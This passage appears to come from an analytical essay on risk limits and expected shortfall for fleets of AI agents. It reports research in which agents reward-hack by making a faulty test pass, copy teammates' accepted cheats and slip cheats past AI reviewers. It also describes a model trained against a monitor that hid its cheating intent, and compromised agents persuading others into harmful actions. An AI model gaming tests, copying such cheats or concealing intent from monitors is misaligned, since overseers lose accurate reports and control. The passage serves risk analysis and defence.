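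Suppose no two agents share a model, their own errors are independent, and each agent causes an average harm of 1 by itself. On calm days, $\lambda$ is 0 and the average harm per agent in a large fleet is 1. On the 1% of days that are stressful, $\lambda$ rises to 0.5 and the average harm is 2. The mean over all days is then 1.01 per agent, but the 99% ES is 2. If $\lambda$ were 0.5 every day, the mean and the ES would both be 2. The gap between them therefore comes from the change in $\lambda$, and using a different model for every agent does not prevent that change.

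Nagaraj and Lee say that such a fleet shares only its environment. The environment is still a common cause, because stress reaches all the agents at once. They show that dividing the fleet into groups helps if the groups have independent periods of stress, but the benefit grows slowly with the number of groups. In their example, about a fifth of the excess of ES over the mean remained with 16 groups. A market panic or the failure of a major cloud service would also hit all the groups together.

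Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that AI agents defer more under stress, but whether they do is unknown. They cite experiments by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals in the same game. This is reassuring about ordinary conditions, but some of the models started to follow the crowd when the instructions told them to maximise profit, so an operator may be able to change $\lambda$ by rewording a prompt.

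### How far a failure spreads

Failures can also pass directly from one agent to another, for instance through shared credentials. Suppose a compromised agent has links to $c$ others on average and passes the compromise along each link with probability $q$. Nagaraj and Lee call $\beta = cq$ the branching ratio. If it is below 1, an outbreak stays small however large the fleet is. Above 1, it can reach a fixed share $S$ of the fleet. An agent escapes only if none of its links brings the compromise, which has probability $e^{-\beta S}$ in a large random network, so

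$$S = 1 - e^{-\beta S} .$$

At a branching ratio of 2, the share $S$ is about 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into $m$ isolated segments cuts the share to $S/m$, which is about 5% with 16 segments.

Dividing a fleet into isolated segments can greatly lower its ES. Suppose that on 1% of days one of a thousand agents, chosen at random, becomes compromised, and that every agent the compromise reaches causes a harm of 1. With a branching ratio of 2, a large outbreak follows about 80% of the time and reaches about 800 agents, so the 99% ES is about 635. Ten isolated segments lower it to about 64. But segmentation limits the spread from each starting point separately, so an attacker who gets into all ten segments, or a faulty update that reaches them all, can still affect about 800 agents.

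Segments also have to separate agents that can talk to each other, because a compromised agent may persuade another to take a harmful action without exploiting a technical flaw. If it can talk to $c'$ others and persuades each with probability $p$, the combined branching ratio is $cq + c'p$. If persuasion adds 0.4 to a technical ratio of 0.8, which is safe by itself, the total of 1.2 exceeds the threshold of 1, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. This sum assumes that a persuaded agent also spreads the technical compromise. If it spreads only the persuasion, one of the two ratios has to exceed 1 by itself to cross the threshold.

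### Agents that copy cheating

The best evidence that agents change each other's behaviour comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Vaid told the agents to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code to satisfy particular tests. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

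When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An operator who tested a hundred such agents separately would expect about seven to cheat, but more than ninety could cheat in a team. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

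Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours but was not told whether a test had accepted it. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This comparison is weaker than the team experiments, because apart from the planted cheater, nobody assigned which agents would have cheating neighbours. The networks also worked on two different problems, and cheating spread on one while none of 3,055 agents cheated on the other. Where cheating spread, it rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The planted cheater's six neighbours made up only about 3% of the other agents that were free to cheat, so most of the early cheating can't have been direct copying. Some agents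 may have cheated because they saw honest agents fail. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty.

Vaid's results are also relevant to limits, because the automated test is itself a control. One sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. An AI reviewer, a stricter control, approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, even though it was almost always marked as rejected. That is about five times the rate for agents working alone, so a reviewer that missed a fixed share of cheats would let through about five times as many.

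Warnings from honest agents worked better, but mainly when they came early. In the networks, they kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% if it marked the cheat as accepted.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Adding a model that doesn't copy could therefore slow the spread. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so an operator would have to test this for each kind of work.

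Training against a monitor can also change how agents cheat. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who rewarded a model during training for reasoning that a monitor found acceptable. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but hid its intention. The monitor's record would have looked better even though the harm continued.

### What each view would have to add

The bound from subadditive limits still holds when agents react to one another, because it holds for any joint distribution. But the operator has to measure each agent's ES inside the fleet and under stress. In the example where $\lambda$ rises to 0.5, an agent causes an average harm of 1 when tested alone and 2 in a stressed fleet. For a hundred agents, limits based on solo tests would sum to 100, but the harm could be 200. Hard ceilings don't need this correction, because an agent that copies others still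 can't spend more than its vault holds.

Euler contributions need a larger correction, because they assume that an agent's size affects only its own losses. Suppose a hundred agents all have a $\lambda$ of 0.5, and fifty of them each cause a harm of 2 by themselves while the other fifty cause none. The average harm is then 2, with 3 recorded for each of the first fifty and 1 for each of the others. Preventing the harm that one of the first fifty causes by itself would lower the fleet's total by 4, not 3. If the other fifty stopped reacting, the total would fall from 200 to about 133, even though they cause no harm by themselves. To divide a budget usefully, an operator would need experiments that change one agent's behaviour and measure the effect on the rest.

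Measures of the whole system can already include agents' reactions in the aggregation function, much as the payment-network model solves for all the banks' payments together. They would also have to include the limits. The operator would calculate the harm with a set of limits in force, adjust the limits, and repeat until the harm and the limits were consistent. This seems to me the most complete of the five approaches, but it depends on a model of how agents react under stress, and nobody has measured that yet.

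A running account still keeps the declared charges within the budget, however the agents behave. It would have to keep blocked actions out of the records that other agents read, though Vaid hasn't tested whether removing rejected attempts to cheat stops agents from copying them. It would also have to renew the agents' budgets at different times, because if they all renew at midnight, all the orders it blocked during the day may arrive just after midnight.

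Removing the shared cause still makes sense against a compromised provider. But adding a second provider doesn't help when agents act alike because they have the same risk control, defer to one another under stress or read the same record of accepted work. Anyone who favours removing shared causes would have to count the limits among them. Varying the limits between agents need not loosen the total, because the subadditive bound depends only on their sum. For example, a hundred limits between 0.5 and 1.5 that average 1 still add up to 100.
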